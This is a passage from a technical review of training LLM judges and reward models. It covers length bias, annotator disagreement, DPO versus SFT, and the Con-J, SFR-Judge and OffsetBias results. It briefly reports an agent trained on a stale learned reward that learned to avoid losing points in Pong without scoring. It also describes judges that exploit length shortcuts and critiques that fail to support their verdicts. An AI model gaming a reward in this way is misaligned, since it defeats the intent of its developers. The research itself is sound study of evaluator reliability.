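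Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a probe for each judge, a small classifier that predicts the human label from the judge's internal activations without changing the judge. The probes reached 84.6%, but length could account for much of that score, since always preferring the shorter response scores 79.9% on these pairs. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained some information about which response was better that their verdicts did not reflect.

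Finding information in a model does not show that the model uses it. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish information that a probe can read, information that changes the judge's verdict when edited, and information that the judge relied on, and they claim evidence only for the first two. Removing a wrong reason for a verdict is also not enough to supply a right one. When they deleted the part of the activations that encoded length, their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, but agreement with the human labels did not change.

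In another experiment, they gave four judges 256 human labels per benchmark and compared a probe with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. The first column of numbers shows how well a classifier could predict the labels from only the lengths of the two responses.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Original verdict | Probe | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 80% | 43.7% | 77.4% | 88.1% |
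| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.7% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 66.7% | 59.2% | 75.3% |

Fine-tuning on a few hundred labels doubled the judges' accuracy on LLMBar. The identification argument is a reason for caution, since a judge could achieve most of this gain, but not all of it, by learning to prefer shorter responses. If length misleads on 20% of the test pairs, a judge that scores 88% must get at least two-fifths of those pairs right. The judges must have learned or recovered something besides length, but the score doesn't show how much they relied on it.

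Length does not predict which answer is preferred in JudgeBench, and fine-tuning did not help there. That fits the suspicion that the LLMBar gain came largely from a surface rule, but JudgeBench's pairs may also have been too hard for 256 labels to make a difference. The result on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, is evidence against the suspicion, because length was not predictive there either and fine-tuning still added 8.6 points. Fine-tuning may have taught the judges the safety standard or some other regularity in that dataset.

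More labels did not guarantee a better judge. When Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 labels from four benchmarks, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.9%. Accuracy on the safety pairs fell from 71.6% to 56.9%, while accuracy on the other pairs rose by 2.5 points. They didn't tune the training settings, and doing so might have prevented the drop.

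The first column shows that length alone predicted 96% of the labels on RewardBench 2, so a high score there is weak evidence that a judge can assess content. On HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, length alone predicted 49%.

### Labels from people who disagree

A preference label is often the majority vote of several people who chose for different reasons. If three people label every pair of responses, one by accuracy, one by brevity and one by friendliness, the majority label goes to whichever response wins on at least two of the three. A judge that copied these labels perfectly would follow a two-out-of-three rule that none of the three people used.

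Annotators often disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that the criteria may allow more than one reasonable rating, in which case a single "gold" label hides the fact that the criteria don't settle the answer. Labels also depend on who the annotators are. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large disagreement between pools of annotators on individual items.

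Majority votes from a few people can also be unstable. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, cite a study of two datasets in which people label whether one sentence follows from another. The study collected 100 labels for each of the items it selected. The majority of the 100 differed from the original majority label for 25% of the selected items from one dataset and 32% from the other. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that when annotators agree barely more than chance, the majority mostly reflects who happened to take part.

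A pooled label can make a judge look better than people when it is no more accurate than they are. Suppose a judge and several people each independently identify the better of two outputs 80% of the time. Any two of the people agree on 68% of pairs. The majority of three people is right 90% of the time, so the judge agrees with that majority on 74% of pairs. A developer who compared 74% with 68% would wrongly conclude that the judge had surpassed the people.

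Real comparisons show the same effect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models agreed more with the majority of three coders than with the individual coders, by an average of 0.08 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which examined judgments of code summaries and similar text, concludes that pooled labels often make model judges appear to match or surpass people.

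One response is to have the judge predict how people's verdicts will divide. Language models are generally poor at this, according to Ni and colleagues (2026), cited in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026). Lyu and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and human verdicts on 14 benchmarks with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which on their scale is 0 when two distributions match and about 0.83 when they don't overlap. A judge that is certain of A when people split 60–40 for A has a distance of 0.40. An untrained 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 0.565.

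Lyu and colleagues reduced that to 0.352 by training a small correction to the judge's activations on individual people's ratings. The best method for adjusting the judge's output probabilities did almost as well, at 0.377. In the same comparison, fine-tuning the judge's weights to match the distribution of human ratings, as *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes, did better still. All of these methods train a model to reproduce recorded human ratings, so the failure to predict disagreement comes more from pooling the labels than from imitation.

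Keeping everyone's ratings makes a judge's task noisier if it isn't told whose rating to predict. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate answers as 14 different characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. They trained a model to predict these ratings from the scores of ten judges. It explained 57.5% of the variance when each rating came from a random character and 69.5% when the target was the average of all 14. Much of the difference is probably sampling noise that averaging removes. For single characters, the figure ranged from 44.2% for the child to 69.3% for a student, so even consistent preferences were not always easy to predict.

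A predicted 60–40 split still doesn't show why either side chose as it did. The study by Morris and colleagues suggests a way to find out. They estimated how much weight each participant gave to nine attributes from choices alone, which are the same kind of data as preference labels. This worked because they varied the attributes from one choice to the next and kept each person's 100 choices together. Preference datasets for judges could be built the same way, with length, tone and accuracy varied separately and every label linked to its annotator. These labels would reveal a good deal about what caused people's choices, but someone would still have to decide which of those causes the judge should copy.

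## Training on pairs of good and bad judgments

A developer can use a preference label to sort a judge's attempts into right and wrong ones, even though the label doesn't give the reason for the preference. SFT trains on the right attempts and discards the rest. Preference optimisation trains on both, so it can penalise a wrong judgment even when most of its wording matches a right one. Several teams have reported large gains from switching to preference optimisation, though some of their comparisons changed the training data as well as the loss.

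### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO is a shortcut through an older, two-stage method. In that method, developers first train a reward model on preferences. They then use reinforcement learning to make a language model produce outputs with a high reward r, and penalise it for moving away from a frozen copy of itself, the reference model π_ref. A number β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result about the model π* that achieves the best balance:

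π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it in practice. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input, so Z(x) cancels out. The loss then depends only on how probable two texts are under two models.

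For a judge, the two texts are judgments of the same responses. With the album pair, one judgment might catch the essay's mistake and end in A, while the other praises the essay's thoroughness and ends in B. Let Δ⁺ be the change in the log-probability of the right judgment since training began, and Δ⁻ the change for the wrong one. The DPO loss is

L = −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

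Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The table shows three possible results of training with β = 0.1.

| Change for the right judgment | Change for the wrong judgment | DPO loss | Change in SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +3 | 0.693 | −3 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.474 | −2 |
| −2 | −7 | 0.474 | +2 |

In the top row, both judgments have become about 20 times more probable. This lowers the SFT loss but leaves the DPO loss unchanged, because the right judgment is no more probable relative to the wrong one than it was before. In the middle row, the right judgment has become more probable and the wrong one less probable, which is the result a developer wants.

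The bottom row has the same DPO loss as the middle one, although the right judgment is now less probable than before training. This is because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, which is 5 in both rows. The lost probability might go to other right judgments with different wording, which would do no harm, or to text with no usable verdict. Developers often add an SFT term to the loss to prevent the second outcome. With a weight of 0.05, that term would lower the combined loss by 0.1 in the middle row and raise it by 0.1 in the bottom one, so training would push the model toward the middle row.

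DPO also weights each training pair. Rafailov and colleagues show that every update raises the probability of the right judgment and lowers that of the wrong one, with a weight of σ(β(Δ⁻ − Δ⁺)). With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 when the gap Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ reaches 5, and 0.007 when it reaches 50. Pairs that the judge already orders correctly therefore have less effect on training as the gap grows. A simpler version of the method without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

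Training on pairs of good and bad judgments removes most of the effect of shared wording, which dilutes SFT. In "Answer 1 has errors, so 2 is better" and "Answer 2 has errors, so 1 is better", the first word has the same context in both judgments, so its contributions to the loss cancel exactly. The later shared words nearly cancel, so most of the update goes to the numbers. Real critiques differ in wording throughout, so a phrase's contributions cancel only on average, and only if the phrase is about as common in wrong judgments as in right ones. For the same reason, the judge will learn any other feature that separates the two groups, even if it is irrelevant to judging well.

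### Con-J

*Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), the published version of *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, describes a judge called Con-J, for "contrastive judgments". The team built it from Qwen2-7B-Instruct in three steps.

The model first writes several judgments of each pair of responses. If its verdict never varies, it gets hints about the winner. The developers then use the human label to pair right judgments with wrong ones. They count a judgment as wrong if it has no clear verdict, which happened when the model ran past a limit of 512 tokens. When they didn't count such judgments as wrong, the judge's outputs kept getting longer during training. Finally, they train the model on the pairs with DPO and a small SFT term.

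No stronger model writes any of Con-J's training text, so Con-J does not learn by imitating one. The labels came from a company's own data, with about 120,000 preferences on writing tasks and 50,000 each on mathematics and code. One person labelled each example and another checked it.

| Version | Writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| SFT on right judgments only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
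| Full method without hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Full method | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 55.6% | 74.8% | 68.1% |

SFT added between 0.8 and 1.8 points, and the full method added between 8.4 and 21.6. These are the most striking results in favour of contrasting good and bad judgments, but the comparison needs a closer look because SFT helped so little. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on teacher bias, SFT on other models' judgments raised a judge's accuracy on MT-Bench by 12 to 14 points.

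One likely reason is that the model had little to learn from SFT, since it had written the right judgments itself and most of them were already fairly probable. The training settings may also have mattered. Ye and colleagues give a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for Con-J but none specifically for the SFT version. They trained a scalar reward model on the same labels at a rate 18 times higher. If SFT ran at Con-J's rate, it may have needed more training. The result shows that, under these settings, a judge learns much more from its own attempts through contrast than through imitation, but it doesn't show how contrast compares with imitating a good teacher.

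The hints, which tell the model the winner of each pair, account for 11.1 of the 18.8 points gained on writing. Without them, the model has no correct judgment to learn from on pairs it always gets wrong, and these are presumably the most instructive. But with a hint, the model is justifying a verdict it didn't reach by itself, so its justification may be wrong even though the label guarantees that the verdict is right.

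A version of Con-J trained on about 80,000 public preference pairs improved unevenly. On RewardBench, accuracy on the hard chat pairs rose from 44.8% to 79.6%, while accuracy on the ordinary chat pairs stayed at 91.3%. On the safety comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy rose only from 67.2% to 68.4%.

Ye and colleagues also trained a version of Con-J without the SFT term. On average, right judgments in the test data became less probable, as in the bottom row of the worked example. The change in their log-probability, multiplied by β, averaged −0.73 for writing, −0.46 for code and −2.37 for mathematics. If β was 0.1, the log-probability of right judgments in mathematics fell by an average of almost 24 nats. This version matched the full method on writing and code but did worse in mathematics.

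The SFT term seems unlikely to have made that difference, because its weight was only 0.000001. With β = 0.1, DPO initially pushes up the probability of the right judgment 50,000 times more strongly than the SFT term does. The developers chose a small weight because every judgment follows the same template, which SFT learns so quickly that a larger weight might damage the judge. Unless the implementation scales the two terms differently, chance may explain the difference in mathematics.

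### Labels with a planted bias

Ye and colleagues tested whether Con-J resists misleading labels by planting biases in pairs of answers to mathematics problems. In every pair, the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong. To create a length bias, they had GPT-4o rephrase the preferred answer without adding information, then appended the rephrasing to it. To create a format bias, they had GPT-4o rewrite the preferred answer in a conversational style and the other in a formal one. They varied the share of biased training pairs from none to all, then tested the judges on unaltered pairs and on pairs with the bias reversed, so that, for example, the wrong answer was the padded one.

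Biased training data harmed Con-J less than it harmed a scalar reward model trained on the same data. Con-J also did better than a version that wrote no critiques once more than a fifth of the training pairs had the format bias or more than a third had the length bias. On unaltered pairs, the versions with and without critiques had similar average scores. But when every training pair had the length bias, the version with critiques scored 58.7% on unaltered pairs whose correct answer was the shorter one, while the version without critiques scored 47.1%.

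In that extreme case, both correctness and length fit every training label, so no loss on the labels could separate them, and any resistance the judge showed must have come from the model it started as. The researchers found direct evidence of this in a milder case, with the format bias in a third of the training pairs. The untrained model had been right in 85.6% of the cases where Con-J was right and the scalar model wrong, compared with 49.8% of the cases where the scalar model was right and Con-J wrong. Con-J also learned something from biased data, since it clearly beat the untrained model on unaltered pairs when up to two-thirds of the training pairs had the format bias.

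A judge that keeps its pretrained standards resists bad labels, but it also resists good labels that conflict with those standards. Ye and colleagues raise this as a problem for developers who want a judge with different values. The experiment can't show whether DPO works better than SFT, because every generative judge in it was trained on contrasting pairs of judgments. It does support having judges write critiques, which they can also learn to do by imitation.

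### Better verdicts with less support from the critiques

Training could improve Con-J's verdicts without improving its reasons, because the labels cover only the verdicts. Ye and colleagues saved six versions of the mathematics judge, trained on between 2,000 and 64,000 pairs, and had GPT-4o rate their critiques. As the judge became more accurate, its critiques became more correct but agreed less with its verdicts.

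In one example, soldiers have built 350 metres a day for three days on a 2,000-metre line, and the question is how much they must build per day to finish in two more days. Answer 1 subtracts wrongly and gets 700 metres, while Answer 2 gets the correct 475. Con-J's critique described Answer 1 as "straightforward and accurate" and Answer 2 as simpler and also correct. Con-J then correctly chose Answer 2, but its critique gave no reason for the choice.

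Six graduate students checked the pattern on 100 test cases, with three rating each case. They gave Con-J's critiques 3.47 out of 5 for correctness and the untrained model's 2.95. For agreement with the verdict, they gave Con-J's critiques 2.87 out of 3 and the untrained model's 2.91. By these ratings, the loss of agreement is small, and much smaller than the gain in correctness.

Con-J's verdicts were also less accurate when agreement was weak. They were right 59.9% of the time when GPT-4o gave the critique 1 or 2 out of 3 for agreement, compared with 85.0% overall. Most of these critiques didn't favor either answer. A developer could send cases with weak agreement to a person, but GPT-4o missed some of them by giving high scores to critiques that praised an answer without saying which one.

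A small follow-up suggests that the quality of the critiques also affects the verdicts. Ye and colleagues trained one judge on 3,181 pairs whose right judgment had top marks for both correctness and agreement, and another on 3,181 pairs with lower marks. The first judge reached 67.6% accuracy and the second 64.3%, compared with 63.4% for the untrained model. Training on the lower-rated pairs therefore added only 0.9 percentage points, even though every verdict was correctly marked. However, the better critiques may have come from clearer questions, which could explain some of the difference between the judges.

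### SFR-Judge

Wang and colleagues applied DPO on a much larger scale to train SFR-Judge, a family of judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. Their 680,000 training pairs cover comparisons, ratings and yes/no questions, and come in three kinds:

- Critique pairs (70%) contrast two full judgments, one with the right verdict and one with a wrong verdict.
- Verdict pairs (15%) are the same judgments without their critiques.
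- Deduction pairs (15%) reverse the task. The model sees a correct judgment and has to reconstruct the responses it was about. The preferred output is the original responses, and the rejected one is an attempt by an 8-billion-parameter model.

In a deduction example for the album pair, the model would receive a critique of B as detailed but wrong about the total, and would have to produce two responses like the bare "4" and the essay. The idea is that a judge should know what kind of response earns a given judgment.

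Unlike Con-J, SFR-Judge learns from a teacher, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which wrote both the right and the wrong judgments. The loss gives DPO and SFT equal weight, but divides the SFT term by the combined length of the input and output. The table shows the averages for the 8-billion-parameter judge with different parts of the method removed.

| Version | Comparisons | Yes/no questions | Ratings (correlation) |
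|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.3% | 82.4% | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2% | 82.8% | 0.66 |
| DPO and SFT, no verdict pairs | 76.3% | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| DPO and SFT, no deduction pairs | 80.3% | 84.8% | 0.70 |
| Full method | 80.9% | 85.4% | 0.68 |

SFT alone achieved only 1.9 points of the full method's 9.6-point gain on comparisons, but nearly all of its gain in correlation on ratings (0.11 out of 0.13). The comparison results therefore support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that SFT alone is suboptimal, but the rating results barely do. Perhaps the untrained model struggled with ratings mainly because it hadn't learned how people use a five-point scale, which examples of correct ratings are enough to teach. The deduction pairs made little difference to any of the three tasks.

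The source of the wrong judgments mattered more. In an earlier version of the project, Wang and colleagues replaced the teacher's wrong judgments with ones written by an 8-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on comparisons fell from 78.8% to 77.6%, and the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses swapped places fell from 85.9% to 80.7%. If a strong model writes every right judgment and a weak model writes every wrong one, a judge can lower its loss by learning to write like the strong model, which doesn't work when the same model writes both.

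SFR-Judge's critiques were also fairly accurate, even though the developers never checked whether the teacher's critiques supported its verdicts. In one test, GPT-4 split critiques into single statements and checked each one. It accepted 83.0% of the statements from the 8-billion-parameter judge and 93.1% from the largest judge, compared with 83.2% from critiques written by people.

### A company's comparison of three losses

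Shortly after Wang and colleagues' preprint, Atla, a company developing a general-purpose judge, ran a small test of the same idea. *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator* (Andrei, 2024) describes two experiments. In one, Atla trained a 70-billion-parameter judge with SFT alone. The judge improved on data like its training set but scored below Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had not had this training, on Atla's aggregate measures. Staff also compared the two models' critiques without knowing which was which, and preferred Llama's on five of six tasks.

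In the other experiment, Atla trained 8-billion-parameter judges with SFT, DPO, and a combination of the two losses that it calls RPO. RPO did best overall. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.49 with the reference scores, compared with 0.43 for both SFT and DPO, and it had the highest accuracy on RewardBench, at 82.0%. DPO did best on one test of comparisons, at 98.9%. On BiGGen Bench, which was unlike the training data, RPO scored slightly below the untrained model but above SFT.

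Atla also found that during training, SFT raised the probability of both accurate and inaccurate judgments, while the combined loss raised the probability of accurate judgments and lowered that of inaccurate ones. Andrei gives few details, but the observation is useful because earlier evidence for this side effect of SFT came from ordinary replies, not judgments. The post is a company's account of a handful of training runs, with no estimate of how much the scores would vary if Atla repeated them. Its clearest result, that the combined loss beats SFT alone, matches what Singh and colleagues found with all three of their base models.

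### Plain SFT on better pairs

Some of the strongest evidence for imitation comes from Wang and colleagues' own results on EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 pairs in which the wrong response has some feature that tends to fool judges. Two judges trained by SFT on bare verdicts, OffsetBias-8B (87.5%) and Skywork-Critic-70B (92.5%), scored higher than SFR-Judge-70B (85.0%).

The training data distinguished those two. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built 8,504 pairs in which the worse response looks better. For some, GPT-4 wrote a new instruction that resembled the original and answered that instead. The researchers paired this polished response to the wrong question with a plainer response to the right one. For the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus answered the original instruction with a deliberate flaw. The researchers then threw out every pair that both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained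 on ordinary data got right. This and other quality checks removed about 60% of what they had generated.

Park and colleagues trained two judges from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same method and loss. They trained the first on 268,000 ordinary preference examples and the second on those examples plus the 8,504 new pairs, which added about 3% to the training data. The first judge scored 66.3% on EvalBiasBench, and the second scored 85.0%, almost 19 points higher.

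Even the ordinary data helped against misleading responses. SFT on the 268,000 examples raised average accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs from 44.8% to 63.7%, compared with 79.0% for GPT-4o. The four judges from 2023 that did worse than guessing on these pairs had also learned by imitation, so imitation alone can't explain their failure.

Skywork describes a similar method for Skywork-Critic. The synthetic data include answers to altered instructions and good answers with subtle errors added, and the training is ordinary instruction tuning on comparisons and chat.

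EvalBiasBench favours these judges. The team that made the OffsetBias data also made the benchmark, and Wang and colleagues point out that Skywork's synthetic data closely resemble it. The benchmark also has only 80 items, few enough that examining them individually changes how the results look. Thirteen are "empty reference" items, in which a user might, for example, ask for a summary but forget to attach the article. The right response asks for the article, and the wrong one summarises an article that doesn't exist. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of correct items.

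| Judge | Training | All 80 items | 13 empty-reference items | Other 67 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-70B | SFT on verdicts | 74 | 13 | 61 |
| OffsetBias-8B | SFT on verdicts | 70 | 12 | 58 |
| SFR-Judge-70B | DPO and SFT | 68 | 5 | 63 |
| SFR-Judge-8B | DPO and SFT | 68 | 7 | 61 |
| Con-J-7B | DPO, tiny SFT term | 66 | 10 | 56 |

SFR-Judge-70B's whole deficit comes from the empty-reference items, and it was slightly ahead on the others. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B got nine of the 13 right, so training made the 8-billion-parameter judge a little worse on them. SFR-Judge's training data included the OffsetBias pairs, but within a much larger mixture. This kind of gap suggests a problem with what the judges learned from the data about incomplete requests, which changing the loss would not obviously fix.

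SFR-Judge has the higher average across seven comparison benchmarks, but the published averages overstate its lead. Wang and colleagues print an average of 80.0% for Skywork-Critic-70B, but the seven scores they list average 81.9%, compared with 84.3% for SFR-Judge-70B. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from two benchmarks. One allows ties, which most judges handled badly, and the other is a companion test to the Prometheus judges, whose training data SFR-Judge also used. On the other five, SFR-Judge-70B averages 86.0% and Skywork-Critic-70B averages 85.9%. At 8 billion parameters, SFR-Judge averages 82.3% on those five and Skywork-Critic 81.0%. SFR-Judge is still more useful for many purposes, even when the two are equally accurate on comparisons, because it also writes critiques, rates and classifies, whereas Skywork-Critic only compares responses and gives no reasons.

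These results are less of a challenge to contrast than they first appear, because SFT on bare verdicts is already contrastive. Suppose a judge can output only A or B, and gives the right verdict a probability of p. The wrong verdict then has a probability of 1 − p, and a little algebra gives

−log p = −log σ(log p − log(1 − p)).

The left side is the SFT loss. The right side is the DPO loss with β = 1 and a reference model that gives both verdicts equal probability. For a judge that writes only a verdict, SFT and DPO therefore differ only in the value of β and the starting point. They differ substantially only when a judge writes critiques, because there are countless possible wrong critiques, and raising the probability of a right one need not lower the probability of any particular wrong one. OffsetBias and Skywork-Critic show that a judge can compare responses well without learning from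 wrong critiques, but not that SFT on critiques works as well as DPO on critiques.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

A controlled comparison of SFT and DPO would give both the same inputs, judgments and amount of computation, and would tune the settings of each. The inputs are the easiest to match, and Con-J's ablation matches them. The judgments are harder to match because DPO by design also trains on wrong judgments, which SFT does not use.

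In most reports, DPO gets more computation than SFT. If reading a text takes one unit of computation and training on it takes about three, SFT uses about three units per example. DPO uses about eight, because it trains on two judgments and the reference model also reads both. With the same budget, an SFT judge could make between two and three passes over its data for each DPO pass. The Con-J and SFR-Judge ablations don't include an SFT judge trained this way. The extra passes might not have helped much, given that Atla's SFT judge overfitted, but testing them would take little computation.

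More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* trains small judges by SFT and, according to its survey of other recipes, did not test whether a preference or reinforcement objective would do better on the same pairs.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter judge in three stages. SFT first teaches it to apply a rubric and write in a fixed format. DPO then targets bias, using pairs in which the preferred judgment follows the rubric and the rejected one is influenced by something irrelevant, such as the order, length or formatting of the responses. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the judge when its ratings of single responses agree with its comparisons between responses. The three stages together use about 16,000 examples.

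The table shows the judge's macro-F1 when one stage at a time is left out. Macro-F1 averages the judge's performance on three verdicts (A, B and tie), so ties count as much as wins even though they are rarer.

| Version | PandaLM (human labels) | JudgeLM | FairJudge's own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 59.9 | 59.5 |
| Without SFT | 68.7 | 63.9 | 57.9 |
| Without DPO | 70.1 | 66.1 | 59.6 |
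| Without reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 64.0 | 59.7 |
| All three stages | 72.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |

Leaving out SFT hurt performance the most on all three tests, and Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT provides the core ability to judge, which the other stages refine. Some of the differences are small, though. On JudgeLM's test, leaving out SFT was only 0.1 points worse than leaving out reinforcement learning. On FairJudge's own benchmark, plain agreement with the labels fell slightly more without DPO (from 71.5% to 68.2%) than without SFT (to 68.6%). Each stage also has its own data, so removing a stage removes training examples as well as a loss function. Still, SFT looks far more useful here than in Con-J. FairJudge's SFT stage taught the judge to use explicit rubrics, while Con-J's SFT version only repeated judgments that its base model could already write.

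Contrastive pairs go out of date as the judge trains. Con-J's wrong judgments are mistakes that the untrained model made, and SFR-Judge's are mistakes that a different model made. Once training has made those mistakes improbable, the judge learns little more from the pairs, and they don't correct any new kinds of mistake it has picked up. Developers can sample fresh judgments and train again. Self-taught Evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter judge trained this way, scored 90.0% on EvalBiasBench and averaged 82.3% on the seven comparison benchmarks, but according to Wang and colleagues it needs five or more rounds of generating data and training. Reinforcement learning draws fresh judgments throughout training, and in September 2026 *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* described it as the dominant way to train a judge.

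## Learning a reward from comparisons

The reward model that Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to avoid is itself an evaluator. Advocates of reward modelling present it as an alternative to imitation because people only have to compare outputs, rather than write an ideal one for the model to copy. This separates it from imitation clearly when the goal is a better writer of summaries, but less clearly when the goal is a better judge, because comparing outputs is the skill a judge has to learn.

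### The Bradley–Terry loss

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers A is

σ(1.2 − 0.4) = 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 69%

where σ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. For each recorded comparison, training lowers

L = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where r is the score. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.37. If the person chose B, it is 1.17, and the update that pushes B's score up and A's down is a little over twice as strong.

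Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss, so a score of 1.2 means nothing until someone compares it with another.

### From video clips to summaries

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it, such as controlling a simulated robot with many joints. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. One network learned a reward from these choices while another learned to maximise that reward, and people kept comparing new clips of its behaviour as it trained. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. On eight standard robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents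 trained on the true reward.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips because their comparisons were more consistent than their absolute scores. On the robotics tasks, a network trained to predict which clip was better also did much better than one trained on error-free numerical scores, probably because the scale of the scores varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

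Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the method into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, based on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They also listed weaknesses of imitation: demonstrations need experts, people's actions reveal little of the thinking behind them, behaviour may generalise less well than a learned reward, and even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. They still saw imitation as a possible stepping stone.

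In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported the best-known early success with language models. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train a summariser with reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original human summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated the human summaries.

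The change of method accounts for only part of those 18 points. The imitating model copied summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, while the comparisons came from labellers whom the researchers had trained and closely monitored. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford a control model that imitated an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. The models trained on feedback also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their advantage over imitation at 6.7 billion parameters.

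Later work suggests how much the missing control could matter. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on Reddit summaries and tested them on news articles. The table shows how often a judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summary to the human reference.

| Training method | Reddit data only | Synthetic news data |
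|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.1% | 83.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 38.3% | 78.5% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on a learned reward | 58.8% | 80.2% |

When only Reddit data were available, the learned reward helped greatly. With news summaries from a larger teacher model, plain imitation did slightly better than either alternative. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, judged the outputs, so some of the gain may reflect a bias toward machine-written prose. The synthetic data also made the models' outputs much less varied.

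### Whether the advantages carry over to a judge

All these results are about the model that writes the summaries. A judge's task differs enough that each argument for reward modelling needs checking again.

Comparing two summaries is easier than writing a good one, but when the model being trained is a judge, the comparison is itself the demonstration. The label "A" that trains a reward model is the same record that verdict-only SFT copies, and it costs the same to collect. Leike and colleagues note that their assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one can fail for yes/no questions, because there are so few possible answers. They add that it holds again once the user also wants an explanation. By that reasoning, people should find it easier to compare two critiques than to write one. But ordinary preference labels don't compare critiques, so a standard reward model doesn't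 benefit.

A learned reward can also rank a new summary above every summary in the training data, which is how a summariser can surpass the people it learned from. The reward model itself can judge better than its labellers in one limited way. If labellers make independent mistakes on 20% of pairs of some kind, a model can learn that the better response wins 80% of the time and always pick it, making no mistakes on those pairs. A judge trained by SFT on the same verdicts can do this too. Neither can average out a mistake that most labellers share, and a reward model may add mistakes of its own. When people improved a summary by shortening it, Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for a separate group of people.

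The remaining argument is that people can label whatever the model currently produces. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the labels at the start of training, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. This argument does concern the evaluator, because the reward model was inaccurate on behaviour missing from its training data. But the benefit comes from the timing of the labels, and developers can retrain an SFT judge on fresh labels just as easily, as in DAgger.

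In one experiment, Stiennon and colleagues ranked summaries by the probability that an imitating summariser assigned to them. On pairs written by models trained with human feedback, this ranking agreed with people at most 50% of the time, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time. This is a good reason not to use a text's probability as a measure of its quality. But it is only weak evidence about judges trained by SFT, because they imitate evaluators, whereas the summariser had imitated writers.

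Stiennon and colleagues' reward model generalised well. It was trained only on Reddit summaries, but it agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). They did not train an SFT judge on the same labels, so we don't know whether one would have done as well.

### A reward model copies its labellers too

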